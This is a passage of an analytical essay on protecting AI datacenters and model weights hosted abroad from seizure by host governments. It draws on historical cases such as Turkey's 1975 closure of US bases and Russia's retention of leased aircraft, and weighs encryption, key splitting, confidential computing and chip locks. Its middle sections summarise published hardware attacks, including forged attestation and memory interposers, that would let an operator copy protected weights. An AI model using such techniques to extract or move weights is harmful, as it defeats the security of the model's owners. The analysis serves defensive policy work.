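The United States had supplied more than 90 percent of Turkey's military equipment, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *NSSM 227*, a government study from August 1975. The OSD Historical Office's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a Pentagon history, records that the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Turkish air force to become ineffective in about six months, the navy to decline badly within nine, and the army to last up to a year. Some members of Congress hoped this would force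 Turkey to make concessions over Cyprus, but Turkey made none.

On 24 July 1975 the House of Representatives voted 223 to 206 against easing the ban. Within 24 hours Turkey announced that it was taking control of the American installations and suspending their work. President Ford complained in his *Statement on Suspension of United States Military Operations in Turkey* (1975) that he had repeatedly warned the House about such consequences. Time's *Turkey* counts 25 installations and about 7,000 American technicians, while Cebeci's *Middle Power Agency* (2026) counts 21 installations and 5,000 people.

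Turkey stopped work at four intelligence stations but let the Americans stay to keep the machines in good condition. It didn't run the listening equipment for itself. It withheld the stations, which the United States wanted back, to coerce the United States into giving Turkey its weapons back.

Turkey also closed a radio navigation station at Kargaburun, where 22 Americans sent signals that helped ships and missile submarines find their position. The U.S. State Department's *Restrictions on U.S. Military Activities (Kargaburun and Izmir)* (1975), a cable from the embassy in Ankara, says the station's inclusion on the list was probably a "simple error". When an American general explained that NATO ships relied on the signals, a Turkish general replied that no Turkish ship had a receiver. The ambassador kept the transmitter on for the time being, but told the staff to switch it off if the new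 Turkish commander asked. The station was still closed in December 1977, when the embassy was drafting a plan to hand it over to Turkey, according to the U.S. State Department's *US Turkish Defense Cooperation Kargaburun Loran Station* (1977).

Turkey could also hinder the Americans without entering their buildings. The U.S. State Department's *GOT Restrictions on U.S. Military Activities* (1975) records that the Americans canceled a supply flight to Ankara on 7 August 1975 because customs officers would have impounded nearly all the cargo. The Americans were also having trouble getting staff and spare parts to their communications sites. The United States protested that Turkey had no right to impose any of these restrictions, but according to the August study, the legal argument had done little to deter the Turks.

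The closures did more damage than the Pentagon expected. By August 1976 the United States had lost over 80 percent of the information it used to get from its sites in Turkey. That cut its total information about Soviet missile tests by 15 percent and its information about Soviet forces around the Black Sea by half. Satellites could do much of the monitoring, but Time pointed out that they could not hover over a launch site for hours to record a rocket's signals.

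In October 1975 Congress eased the ban and released $185 million of equipment, including 24 fighter jets for which Turkey had been paying installments and storage fees, but Turkey kept the stations closed. In March 1976 the two governments signed an agreement that would have reopened them in return for $1 billion in aid over four years, but Congress never approved it. Turkey let the bases resume work only after the United States ended the embargo in September 1978, and then only for a year, according to The Washington Post's *Turkey Demands More U.S. Aid for Use of Bases* (1979). Early in 1979 the United States lost its listening posts in Iran because of the revolution there, and in May Turkey asked for more aid to extend the arrangement. The two countries signed a lasting agreement in March 1980, on terms that Cebeci considers better for Turkey than any before.

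The seizure worked well for Turkey, even though it depended on the United States for almost all its equipment. The United States had already stopped deliveries, so Turkey had less to lose by retaliating. The United States could repeat this mistake with AI chips. If it stopped supplying a host country over an unrelated dispute, the American datacenters there would be an obvious target. The threat of a parts embargo can deter seizure only if partners keep delivering parts until a seizure happens.

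The forecast also seems to have been too pessimistic. Six months after the ban began, the Turkish air force was still flying, though it flew fewer hours and stripped some aircraft to repair others. It also bought fighters from Italy, and the navy acquired submarines from Germany. *The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978 and Its Effects*, a thesis, concludes that the embargo eventually helped Turkey build a strong arms industry of its own.

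### More sites and foreign staff

Having two dozen sites did not protect the Americans in Turkey, because a government with an army can send officers to all of them at once. Dividing a country's datacenters into smaller ones would add little protection, because the country's compute share s would stay the same and one site would still be enough to copy the model. However, seizing more sites would involve more officials who might leak the plan, which would give the owner time to delete the weights.

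Whom a site serves may matter more. Turkey left Incirlik air base open for NATO work because it wanted to stay in the alliance. Cebeci argues that Turkey spared NATO functions deliberately, to show resolve without giving Washington a reason for a permanent break. A datacenter that serves the host's own hospitals and several partner states would similarly be more awkward to close than one that serves only an American company. But Turkey closed Kargaburun, perhaps by mistake, even though it served NATO ships.

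Foreign guards would make it politically harder to seize a datacenter, because the host would have to arrest or injure an ally's citizens to get past them. They could not hold the site against the host's army, so this only works if they refuse to leave. In Turkey, the American staff followed Turkish orders because both governments expected to remain allies, and company guards would probably do the same. The host would also have to agree to foreign guards. The United States seems very unlikely to let Japanese or Dutch soldiers guard a datacenter in Texas, although it has stationed its own troops in both countries for decades.

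Unarmed technicians from several partner states would be easier for the host to accept. They could raise the alarm, refuse to work for the host and perhaps erase the machines before its officials reached them. After a seizure, their governments would have to decide whether to call them home. If the technicians stay to protect equipment that their countries hope to recover, as the Americans did in Turkey, they also preserve it for the host. If they leave, the host loses their skills, but the partners can no longer see what it is doing.

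### The power cut at Incirlik

Incirlik air base's NATO status did not prevent the Turkish government from cutting its outside power supply in 2016. On the night of 15 July, part of the Turkish military attempted a coup, and tanker aircraft from the base refueled fighters that the plotters were flying. The next day the government cut the power and closed the airspace around the base. Police arrested the Turkish base commander. American aircraft resumed missions against the Islamic State within about a day, but the base ran on backup generators for almost a week.

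The government was acting against Turkish officers, not the Americans, but it cut power to a base where the United States kept about 50 nuclear weapons, according to an estimate published by the National Security Archive (2019). A partner's datacenter could likewise lose power during a domestic crisis unrelated to AI.

The generators kept Incirlik running because an air base needs much less power than a large datacenter. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter of fuel, so a one-gigawatt campus would burn 6 million liters a day. That would take about 170 road tankers a day, and the host country's police could stop them all at the gate.

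Some operators have their own gas-fired power plants, which would protect them against a cut in grid power. But Brookings notes that these plants still depend on scarce gas and turbines, and the host can close a pipeline as easily as it can cut grid power. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel, but a gigawatt of steady power would take about 80 square kilometers of panels even in a sunny country. On-site power therefore mainly gives the owner more time, but it can't keep a datacenter running against the host's wishes.

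### Russia's leased aircraft

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying about 500 aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. Western sanctions ended the leases and banned the supply of parts and maintenance. On 10 March Russia prohibited the export of the aircraft, and four days later a new law let airlines register them in Russia. The owners got a few dozen back, but more than 400, worth around $10 billion, stayed in Russia.

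Airbus and Boeing aircraft need regular inspections and a steady supply of certified parts, so many people in the industry expected Russia's fleet to shrink quickly. Russian officials planned to dismantle some aircraft to keep the rest flying through 2025. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, had begun stripping jets for parts, including an almost new Airbus A350. In 2023 Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for repairs.

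Russian airlines also bought the forbidden parts. Reuters examined customs records and found that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached them between May 2022 and June 2023, often through middlemen in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and China. Russian airlines carried about 112 million passengers in 2024, roughly as many as in 2021, mostly in Western aircraft.

The newest aircraft have been harder to keep flying. By autumn 2024 about half of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service, largely because of their American-made engines. The engines had serious defects that affected airlines everywhere, but Russian airlines could not send theirs to the manufacturer. Safety may also have suffered, which passenger numbers do not measure.

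The leasing companies have recovered much of their money, some of it from Russia. In September 2023 a Russian insurer paid AerCap, the world's largest aircraft leasing company, $645 million for 17 aircraft and five spare engines. Other leasing companies made similar deals, which let Russian airlines keep the aircraft legally. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that several leasing companies had lost their aircraft when Russia banned exporting them, and that their war-risk insurers had to pay. The judge awarded AerCap about $1 billion. Much of the cost of the seizure therefore fell on Western insurers, which is one reason Russia suffered so little for it.

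### How long seized chips would last

No safety regulator can order AI chips out of service, and a datacenter can keep running when some of them fail. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 model, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and faulty chip memory another 72. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would fail in a year. The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because some of the chips would work again after a restart or repair.

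The table assumes that the host replaces no failed chips and that the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year.

| Years since the last delivery | Chips still working | Site's share of world compute, relative to its original share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 36% |
| 2 | 83% | 13% |
| 3 | 75% | 5% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.6% |

The chips would become outdated long before they wore out. Operators normally replace them after three to six years because newer ones do more work for the same power, but a host that could not buy newer ones would have good reason to keep the old ones running.

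H100s usually sit eight to a server. If 9 percent of the chips fail at random in a year, only 47 percent of the servers will still have all eight working. Technicians could lose little more than the failed chips by moving good chips out of broken servers, as Turkey and Russia did with aircraft parts. This would be harder with Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled racks, which link 72 chips.

The host could probably find people to do the repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from sale there, and one repaired up to 500 a month. The smugglers who have supplied China with hundreds of thousands of chips could also sell spares to a host under embargo. Pumps, fans and transformers come from many manufacturers. A lack of parts might make a seized datacenter somewhat less efficient, but would be unlikely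 to stop it in its first year or two.

A ban on spare parts would therefore add little to the harm that a ban on new chips would do.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Putting datacenters in more countries also brings them within reach of more enemies. On 1 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an Amazon datacenter in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) carries Amazon's statement. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

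The Emirati authorities cut the power to a cluster of Amazon datacenters after a fire broke out (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*). Amazon at first expected to need at least a day to restore it. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). By 3 March Amazon was warning customers that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). After further strikes, Amazon said that its Emirati and Bahraini operations would need months to return to normal (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

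Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the Emirati region's three zones offline. The zones protected customers well against an ordinary fire or power failure, but much less well against an enemy that could attack several buildings on the same day. Sites in Canada, Norway and Japan would be harder for one attacker to hit together, but some allies are exposed too, such as South Korea, whose capital is about 50 kilometers from North Korea.

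The danger also makes a site more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million of coverage. In their model, a long war would move the Emirates from first to sixth among ten countries ranked by return on a new datacenter. Owners can build underground or install jammers and air defenses, but Brookings doubts that these would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. In most countries, only the host's military may operate air defenses, so the owner would depend for protection on the same government that might seize the site.

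### Threatening to destroy a seized site

If a few drones can shut down a datacenter, a partner could threaten to disable one that a host had seized. Destroying the cooling system or the transformers would be enough, even if the chips survived, and large transformers often take more than a year to replace. The host would then gain little from the hardware, although it could still keep any weights it had copied to another site.

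Many allies have the weapons to strike a seized datacenter, but they probably would not use them. A strike could kill technicians, including the attacking ally's own citizens, and would be an act of war against a country it had promised to defend. It would also destroy property that the attacking ally might otherwise recover through negotiation. The United States offered Turkey money and weapons rather than try to retake its stations there by force, even though it was far stronger and had lost irreplaceable information about Soviet missiles.

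An American threat to strike a small host country would still be more credible than a Dutch threat to strike the United States. The American military could strike most countries without fearing much military retaliation, whereas a Dutch government that bombed Texas would risk its country's survival. Such threats are therefore least credible against the United States, which hosts the most compute.

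Partners could make the threat of destruction more believable by arranging to carry it out without an attack. Their technicians could damage the machines before leaving, or the project could build in a way to disable the chips remotely. Sabotage by staff would be less likely to start a war than a missile strike, but the staff would have to act quickly while the host's police were entering the building.

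Hardening a datacenter also weakens a partner's threat to destroy it. An underground site with its own power plant and air defenses would be much safer from an enemy like Iran, but if the host seized the site, the same defenses would protect it from its former partners.

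## Cryptographic safeguards for the model weights

Guards, generators and spare parts might slow down a host that wants the chips, but they do little to stop it from copying the model. Encryption could prevent copying if the owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key in another country. A government that seized the datacenter would then get working chips and a file it couldn't read. But chips can't run an encrypted model at a useful speed, so the weights have to be readable inside the host's machines whenever the model is running.

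### From the disk to the chip

When the model isn't running, its weights are stored as a file on the datacenter's disks. The weights of Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model would take up 72 terabytes at one byte each. When the operator starts the model, the servers load the weights into the AI chips' memory, where they stay while the model runs.

Encryption at rest scrambles the file with a key, typically a random 256-bit (32-byte) number. No known method can recover the file without the key in any useful time. The owner can therefore leave all 72 terabytes with the host and keep only the key abroad. Each server must then request the key when it starts.

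| Stage | Ordinary datacenter | Encrypted file, key abroad | Encrypted file, key abroad, confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anyone who controls the machines | Only the key holder | Only the key holder |
| Loading | Anyone who controls the machines | Anyone who controls the machines | Only someone who can break the processor's protection |
| Use | Anyone who controls the machines | Anyone who controls the machines | Only someone who can break the processor's or the AI chip's protection |

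If an American developer encrypts its model weights and keeps the key in California, a Dutch government that seizes a datacenter in Rotterdam can't read the weights stored there. But the US government could cut off Dutch access to the model without seizing the site, by ordering the developer to withhold the key. The developer also normally has an unencrypted copy at home, and keeping the key abroad wouldn't protect that copy.

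Remote attestation is meant to show the key holder what kind of machine will receive the model's key before it is sent. In remote attestation, a chip provides a signed statement about its hardware and software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each H100 at the factory, and that only a security processor on the chip can use it. The chip signs a report about itself, and the server's main processor signs another about the software it has loaded. The key holder checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the software is on an approved list. If both checks pass, the key holder sends the model's key, encrypted so that only that machine can decrypt it.

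Even if the chips work as intended, attestation proves only which code a machine loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such system, points out that it does not prove the code is correct. If the approved program has a hidden way to export the weights, a machine running it will still pass the check, so partner states would have to inspect the program and approve every update.

Attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the user noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the signed report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. A partner state could approve a machine in Ottawa and unknowingly send the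 key to a different one.

### Splitting the key among nine countries

MacAskill's plan would divide the encrypted weights among the nine founding members, "if technically feasible", so that there is no single key holder. The easiest way to do this is to divide the key with threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979. Each share is as large as the secret, so a share of the key is about 32 bytes, whereas dividing the weights themselves this way would give every founder another 72 terabytes to store.

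Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a line, three points determine a parabola, and k points determine a curve whose highest power of x is k − 1. The secret is the curve's height at x = 0. Each holder gets one other point on the curve.

Suppose the secret is 9 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the system chooses two more numbers at random, say 4 and 2, which gives

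f(x) = 9 + 4x + 2x²

All results are remainders after division by 17. The five shares are f(1) = 15, f(2) = 8, f(3) = 5, f(4) = 6 and f(5) = 11. The first three holders can recover the secret with the formula

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 24 + 5 = 26

which leaves 9 after division by 17. If the first two holders try it without the third, they get 21 plus an unknown number. That number could be anything from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. They have learned nothing, however much computing power they have.

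For MacAskill's two-thirds rule, the curve would have powers of x up to the fifth, and the remainders would come from dividing by a prime number larger than any possible key. Any six founders could then rebuild the key, and any four could block it. A host that seized its datacenters would need five more shares besides its own.

A higher threshold makes a seizure less useful, but it also makes it easier for founders to withhold the model from everyone. The table uses invented probabilities to show how quickly both effects grow. Each of the other eight founders has a 20 percent chance of giving its share to a host that has seized the machines. In normal times, each of the nine founders has a 20 percent chance of refusing a reasonable request. All decide independently.

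| Shares needed | Founders who can block | Chance that a seizing host gets the key | Chance that a reasonable request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6% | 2% |
| 6 | 4 | 1% | 9% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.01% | 56% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.0003% | 87% |

On these numbers, a threshold of six is sensible. But the founders would probably not decide independently. The United States could pressure all eight others at once, and if five gave in together, the chance of a successful seizure would be much higher than 1 percent. Four founders could also withhold their shares to win a concession on something else. Any threshold that prevented this would weaken the protection against seizure, because both depend on the founders' power to refuse to release their shares.

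The founders would also have to keep their shares safe, because if four lost theirs, nobody could ever decrypt the file. A backup of the whole key would guard against this but would be an obvious target for theft. Whoever creates the key could keep a copy, but all nine founders could instead create it jointly, using methods that keep anyone from seeing the whole key.

### After the founders release the key

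Once six founders have released the key, a machine in the host country holds the weights in readable form. Gu and colleagues write that code and data "must ultimately be in plaintext within the GPU's device memory" for the GPU to process them. On an ordinary server, anyone with an administrator account could then copy the model, and the founders' shares of the key would no longer protect it. The founders could encrypt the next version with a new key, but the copy would remain usable.

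The founders also couldn't vote each time a machine needed the key. Meta's training run with 16,384 chips had about eight unexpected interruptions a day, and a larger project would have many more. Each founder would probably run a server that automatically supplied its share of the key to approved machines until its government turned the server off. After a seizure, the host could keep starting machines until at least four governments noticed and turned off their servers.

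Training would expose the weights for longer than a brief test of a finished model, because the chips update the weights at every step for months and need readable copies throughout. The training machines can at least protect their saved progress with public-key encryption, in which one key locks a file and a different key opens it. These machines would have only the locking key, while the founders would share the other. But a company that had trained the model on ordinary machines before joining the project might already have a readable copy.

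### Confidential computing on current chips

Confidential computing is designed to hide the weights from whoever operates the server while the model runs. It requires a main processor and an AI chip that both support it. Intel's version for processors is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor runs the program in a sealed-off part of the server, called a confidential virtual machine, and encrypts that machine's memory with a key that administrators never see.

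Nvidia added matching protection to its AI chips with the H100. The chip encrypts everything it exchanges with the main processor, blocks its debugging ports and keeps other software out of the protected part of its memory. The weights are readable inside that memory, and their main protection is that the memory sits in the same sealed package as the chip. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to read the memory is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This would deter a thief more than a government, which would have thousands of chips to practice on.

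Confidential computing now slows a running model only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Well-configured systems ran models about 1 to 3 percent slower with protection, and badly configured ones 30 to 40 percent slower. Training was 10 to 13 percent slower, because the chips exchange much more data and have to encrypt it all. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. They also used a single server, whereas a frontier model would need many, and they expect protecting traffic between servers to be harder.

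Confidential computing helps a good deal if a government cuts the power when it seizes a site. Nvidia says the H100 wipes its encryption keys when it resets and blocks access to its memory until it has erased the contents, so the new operator would have to ask the founders for the model's key again. If the host keeps the power on, the machines could go on answering requests. The host could then use the model without reading the weights, unless the protected program accepted only requests that the partners had authorized.

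Nothing in the design keeps the machines available to the partners. Nvidia says it does not try to prevent denial of service, such as disconnecting the power or network, or "sophisticated" physical attacks. It does say that devices attached to the server's memory should not be able to leak data, but researchers have since shown that cheap devices of this kind can defeat the main processor's protection.

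### Attacks by people who can open the server

In the autumn of 2025, university researchers announced three attacks that require access to a server's hardware. KU Leuven reports that its researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which SecurityWeek covers in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SGX, which appears in the table, is an older Intel system that protects individual programs. The same team extended its work to newer memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a further attack that followed in September 2026.

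| Attack | Described by | What the researchers broke | Stated equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | KU Leuven | Confidentiality on Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Under €50 |
| WireTap (2025) | SecurityWeek | Attestation on Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Chuang and colleagues | Attestation on Intel SGX and TDX; secret keys inside AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | De Meulemeester and colleagues | Memory protection on Intel and AMD; attestation on Intel TDX | $159 in parts |

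Chuang and colleagues report that earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. A government could easily afford even that, so the low prices matter mainly because they show that the attacks don't require rare skills or special factories. The DDRop team has also published its designs and says someone can install the device in minutes.

An Nvidia chip's security depends on the main processor beside it, so these researchers didn't need to read the memory inside the chip, and none of them did. An attacker who can read the confidential virtual machine's memory can copy the weights as they pass through it on their way to the chip.

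Forged attestation is even worse for a plan that relies on keys held abroad. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel processor and used it to produce valid-looking reports for machines with no protection at all. They also passed Nvidia's check by using a report from a different computer. If a host did this, the founders' servers would accept its request and send the model's key to an unprotected machine. The host would need to tamper with only one server, and could do so months before anyone suspected a seizure.

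DDRop can also make a machine the attacker controls look like a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers could read another user's protected memory only in TDX's default mode. The optional, stronger mode would prevent that but not the forged attestation.

Some newer attacks need only control of the server's software, which a host would also have. *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets a malicious operator read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that leaks data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, but the host might not install it. The key holders could then refuse keys to machines with outdated software, as long as they could still trust the attestation reports.

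The manufacturers say their products are not meant to resist attacks through the server's memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated policy, as in December 2025, when it released updates against a different attack that required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But Intel has told researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

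This position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, who want protection from hackers and dishonest administrators and can usually rely on Amazon or Microsoft to guard the building. Chuang and colleagues discuss two further precautions. Operators can check that a machine is in an approved datacenter, or accept only specific processors they know are in safe places. Neither would help against a host government, because after a seizure every processor would still be on the approved list and in the approved building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list government-compelled access as one way an attacker might reach the hardware.

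The partners have some protection because an attacker generally has to switch a server off to install a device in its memory, which wipes the weights and the keys from that server. If the founders stop supplying keys as soon as they learn of a seizure, the host can't reload the model on the altered machine. The hardware attacks are therefore most dangerous while relations are still good and the key servers still supply keys. Partners could send inspectors to open servers at random and look for added devices.

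*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that international agreements should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, since nobody can make hardware that a state could never break into. Detecting violations works for nuclear inspections because a country that diverts uranium still needs time to turn it into a weapon. But a host country that has copied a model can use it the same day, so an inspection a week later would come too late to protect the weights.

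The United States has a further advantage because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, users must trust that AMD built no backdoor into its chips, keeps its root keys secure and supplies genuine certificates. If Washington could force a manufacturer to sign a false certificate or a compromised update, it would not need to open a server. It is unclear whether American law would allow such an order, and the company might well fight it, but partner states could not easily detect it. Confidential computing would therefore protect an American company's model in the Netherlands better than it would protect a Dutch company's model in Texas.

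### Computing on data that nobody can read

Fully homomorphic encryption can keep the weights unreadable even while the model runs. The computer does arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer that only the key holder can decrypt, so a host could take the machines apart without finding anything readable.

Computing on encrypted data is extremely slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small model with 8 billion parameters on one H100. Processing 128 tokens took 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 seconds for their baseline, an earlier method. Without encryption, the same work takes about 2 trillion calculations, which an H100 can do in about 5 milliseconds at 40 percent of its peak speed. Encryption therefore made the work roughly 70,000 times slower. With that slowdown, servers that could otherwise run 50,000 copies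 of Epoch AI's hypothetical model could run about one.

Fan and colleagues also encrypted only the user's text, so the server could still read the weights, the part that needs protection here. Encrypting the weights as well would take even more computation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers is more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

An alternative is to split the weights into secret shares and compute on those. A weight of 9 might be stored as 20 in Ottawa and −11 in Tokyo, so that neither share reveals it on its own. The sites can add shared numbers separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. *Federated Inference* (2026) describes how to run a whole model this way, with both the weights and the input divided into shares. The sites can rebuild the weights if they pool their shares, so protection depends on at least one host withholding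 its shares from the others.

This is also slow. *FESC* (2026) cites a system called PUMA that takes five minutes to run LLaMA-7B, which is slightly smaller than the model Fan and colleagues used. Progress since then has been useful but modest. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made a leading two-server method 1.24 to 1.5 times faster and reduced the data exchanged by 9 to 16 percent, using small models with public weights. According to *SharedRequest* (2026), such methods still require too much computation and communication to scale well.

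Putting the servers in different countries would add delay. A message takes about 70 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back. If a model had 32 layers and each needed only ten exchanges, every token would require about 22 seconds of waiting. Faster chips would not help, because most of that time is spent sending signals across the ocean. Neither method is practical for a frontier model, though either could protect a small calculation, such as one involving the key itself.

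### Dividing the model among countries

*Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes an approach that takes much less computation. Each country holds only some of the model's successive layers, runs them, and sends the results to the next country.

If the model were only split into parts, a thief could copy one part now and another next year. The paper's solution is to keep changing the parts so that only copies taken at the same time work together. Suppose the first part multiplies its results by 2 before sending them and the second divides them by 2. An hour later, both switch to 5. The model works as before, but a thief who joins the old first part to the new second part gets results that are too small by a factor of 2.5. The real method uses random transformations of long lists of numbers, which are much harder to guess.

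In tests on language models with billions of parameters, performance did not change even after 10,000 such alterations, which added almost no communication or memory overhead. The paper also estimates that a thief who used further training to make mismatched parts fit would spend about as much as training the model from scratch. This is strong protection if it holds for much larger models, but it doesn't stop hosts from combining their parts from the same moment.

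A model divided among all nine founders would respond slowly because of the distance between them. A loop through the nine countries is about 40,000 kilometers long, and light takes 0.2 seconds to travel that far through optical fiber. Each token has to go around the loop before the model can start on the next, so a user would get at most five tokens a second. The datacenters could still serve many users at once, and some research tasks don't need quick responses. A loop through Britain, the Netherlands and Germany would take only about a hundredth of a second, which is fast enough for ordinary use, but those three neighbors would be more likely to act together.

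If a model is divided among countries without duplicates, any one of them can stop it by withdrawing, just as it could if the key needed all nine shares. If the United States withdrew and kept the half of the model that ran on its chips, it would need to train only the missing half, which would probably cost less than starting again.

Splitting the model between countries works better for a company worried about seizure by a small host country. An American developer could run most of its model in Norway and keep a few essential layers in California. Each token would then require a round trip of roughly 17,000 kilometers, which would limit a user to about twelve tokens a second. If the Norwegian government seized the datacenter, it would not get a usable model. However, the US government could stop the Norwegian site from running the model by ordering the developer to switch off a few servers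 in California.

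## Locks that stop seized chips from working

Even if encryption keeps a model's weights secret, a host that seizes a datacenter still has the chips. It can erase them and run its own model, or an open-weight model that anyone can download. To prevent this, the partners would need a lock on the chips themselves.

A kill switch leaves a chip running until someone outside sends a signal to stop it. An expiring license stops the chip after a limited time unless someone outside has sent a new one. AI chips have neither now, but the United States has put locks on nuclear weapons stationed with its allies since the 1960s, for much the same reason.

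### American nuclear weapons in Europe

By 1960 allied crews in several NATO countries operated aircraft and missiles ready to deliver American nuclear warheads, which stayed in the custody of American soldiers. Members of Congress who toured the bases that December found that the only guard beside a loaded allied aircraft could be one young American with a rifle. President Kennedy halted further deliveries until there were plans for a lock, according to the National Security Archive. Officials wanted the lock to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and to stop a deranged person from firing one.

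A task force under General Earle Partridge had found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control, but it recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allied forces, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. Kennedy could lock every weapon in NATO, only the most dangerous systems (such as the long-range Jupiter missiles), or only the weapons assigned to allies, according to *NSAM 160*, a file of papers prepared for his decision. He chose to lock them all, including those of American forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962.

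The lock, called a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming the warhead without a code. An allied crew could guard a bomb and load it onto an aircraft but could not set it off until American commanders released the code. Some early locks had a single four-digit code. Someone trying one code a minute could have tested all 10,000 in a week. Later locks had longer codes and shut down after several wrong guesses.

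The locks took time to install, and the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without Kennedy's permission.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing the lock on a nuclear bomb to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". But an ally with a good laboratory could still have taken the bomb apart and kept the plutonium or uranium, which is the hardest part of a bomb to make. Locked chips are safer in this respect because nobody can melt one down and make a working chip from the silicon.

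Chips are also harder to protect than bombs because they have to stay unlocked all day to be useful, while a bomb can stay locked for its whole life. A host that seized a running datacenter would therefore get chips that were already unlocked. The Joint Chiefs had also objected that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use. Datacenter operators would have stronger grounds for this objection, since they need their machines every minute.

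### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, to be carried by 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen bombers. Ukraine took charge of the bases and had the troops swear loyalty to it, but the codes needed to use the weapons stayed in Moscow.

Ukraine was better equipped than most countries to get around the codes. One of its factories had built some of the missiles, and a design bureau in Kharkiv had worked on their guidance systems. A common estimate was that it would need 12 to 18 months to gain full control. But it had no plant for making or maintaining warheads, and its economy was collapsing. In 1994, under heavy pressure from Russia and the United States, it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, debt relief and security assurances. The last warheads left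 in June 1996.

It is hard to say how much the missing codes contributed to this decision. Custody still had value without them, because Ukraine could refuse to hand over the warheads and bargained with them for more than two years. A lock on AI chips would have the same weakness. It could stop a host from using the machines, but the host could still withhold them from its partners or demand something for their return.

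Delaying a thief is much more useful when the stolen goods are chips than when they are nuclear weapons. A country that wants a lasting nuclear deterrent might think it worthwhile to spend 18 months unlocking seized weapons. But with the world's compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a seized datacenter that took 18 months to unlock would have only a quarter of its original share of the world total.

### What happens when the host cuts the cable

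A kill switch works only if its signal reaches the chips. A government planning a seizure can first cut the cables and jam any radio or satellite link, and the chips will then keep running. The partners would have to send the signal before that, when they might not yet know about the planned seizure. With an expiring license, the chips stop working unless they receive a renewal, so a government that cuts them off also causes them to lock when the license runs out.

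| Event | Kill switch | Expiring license |
|---|---|---|
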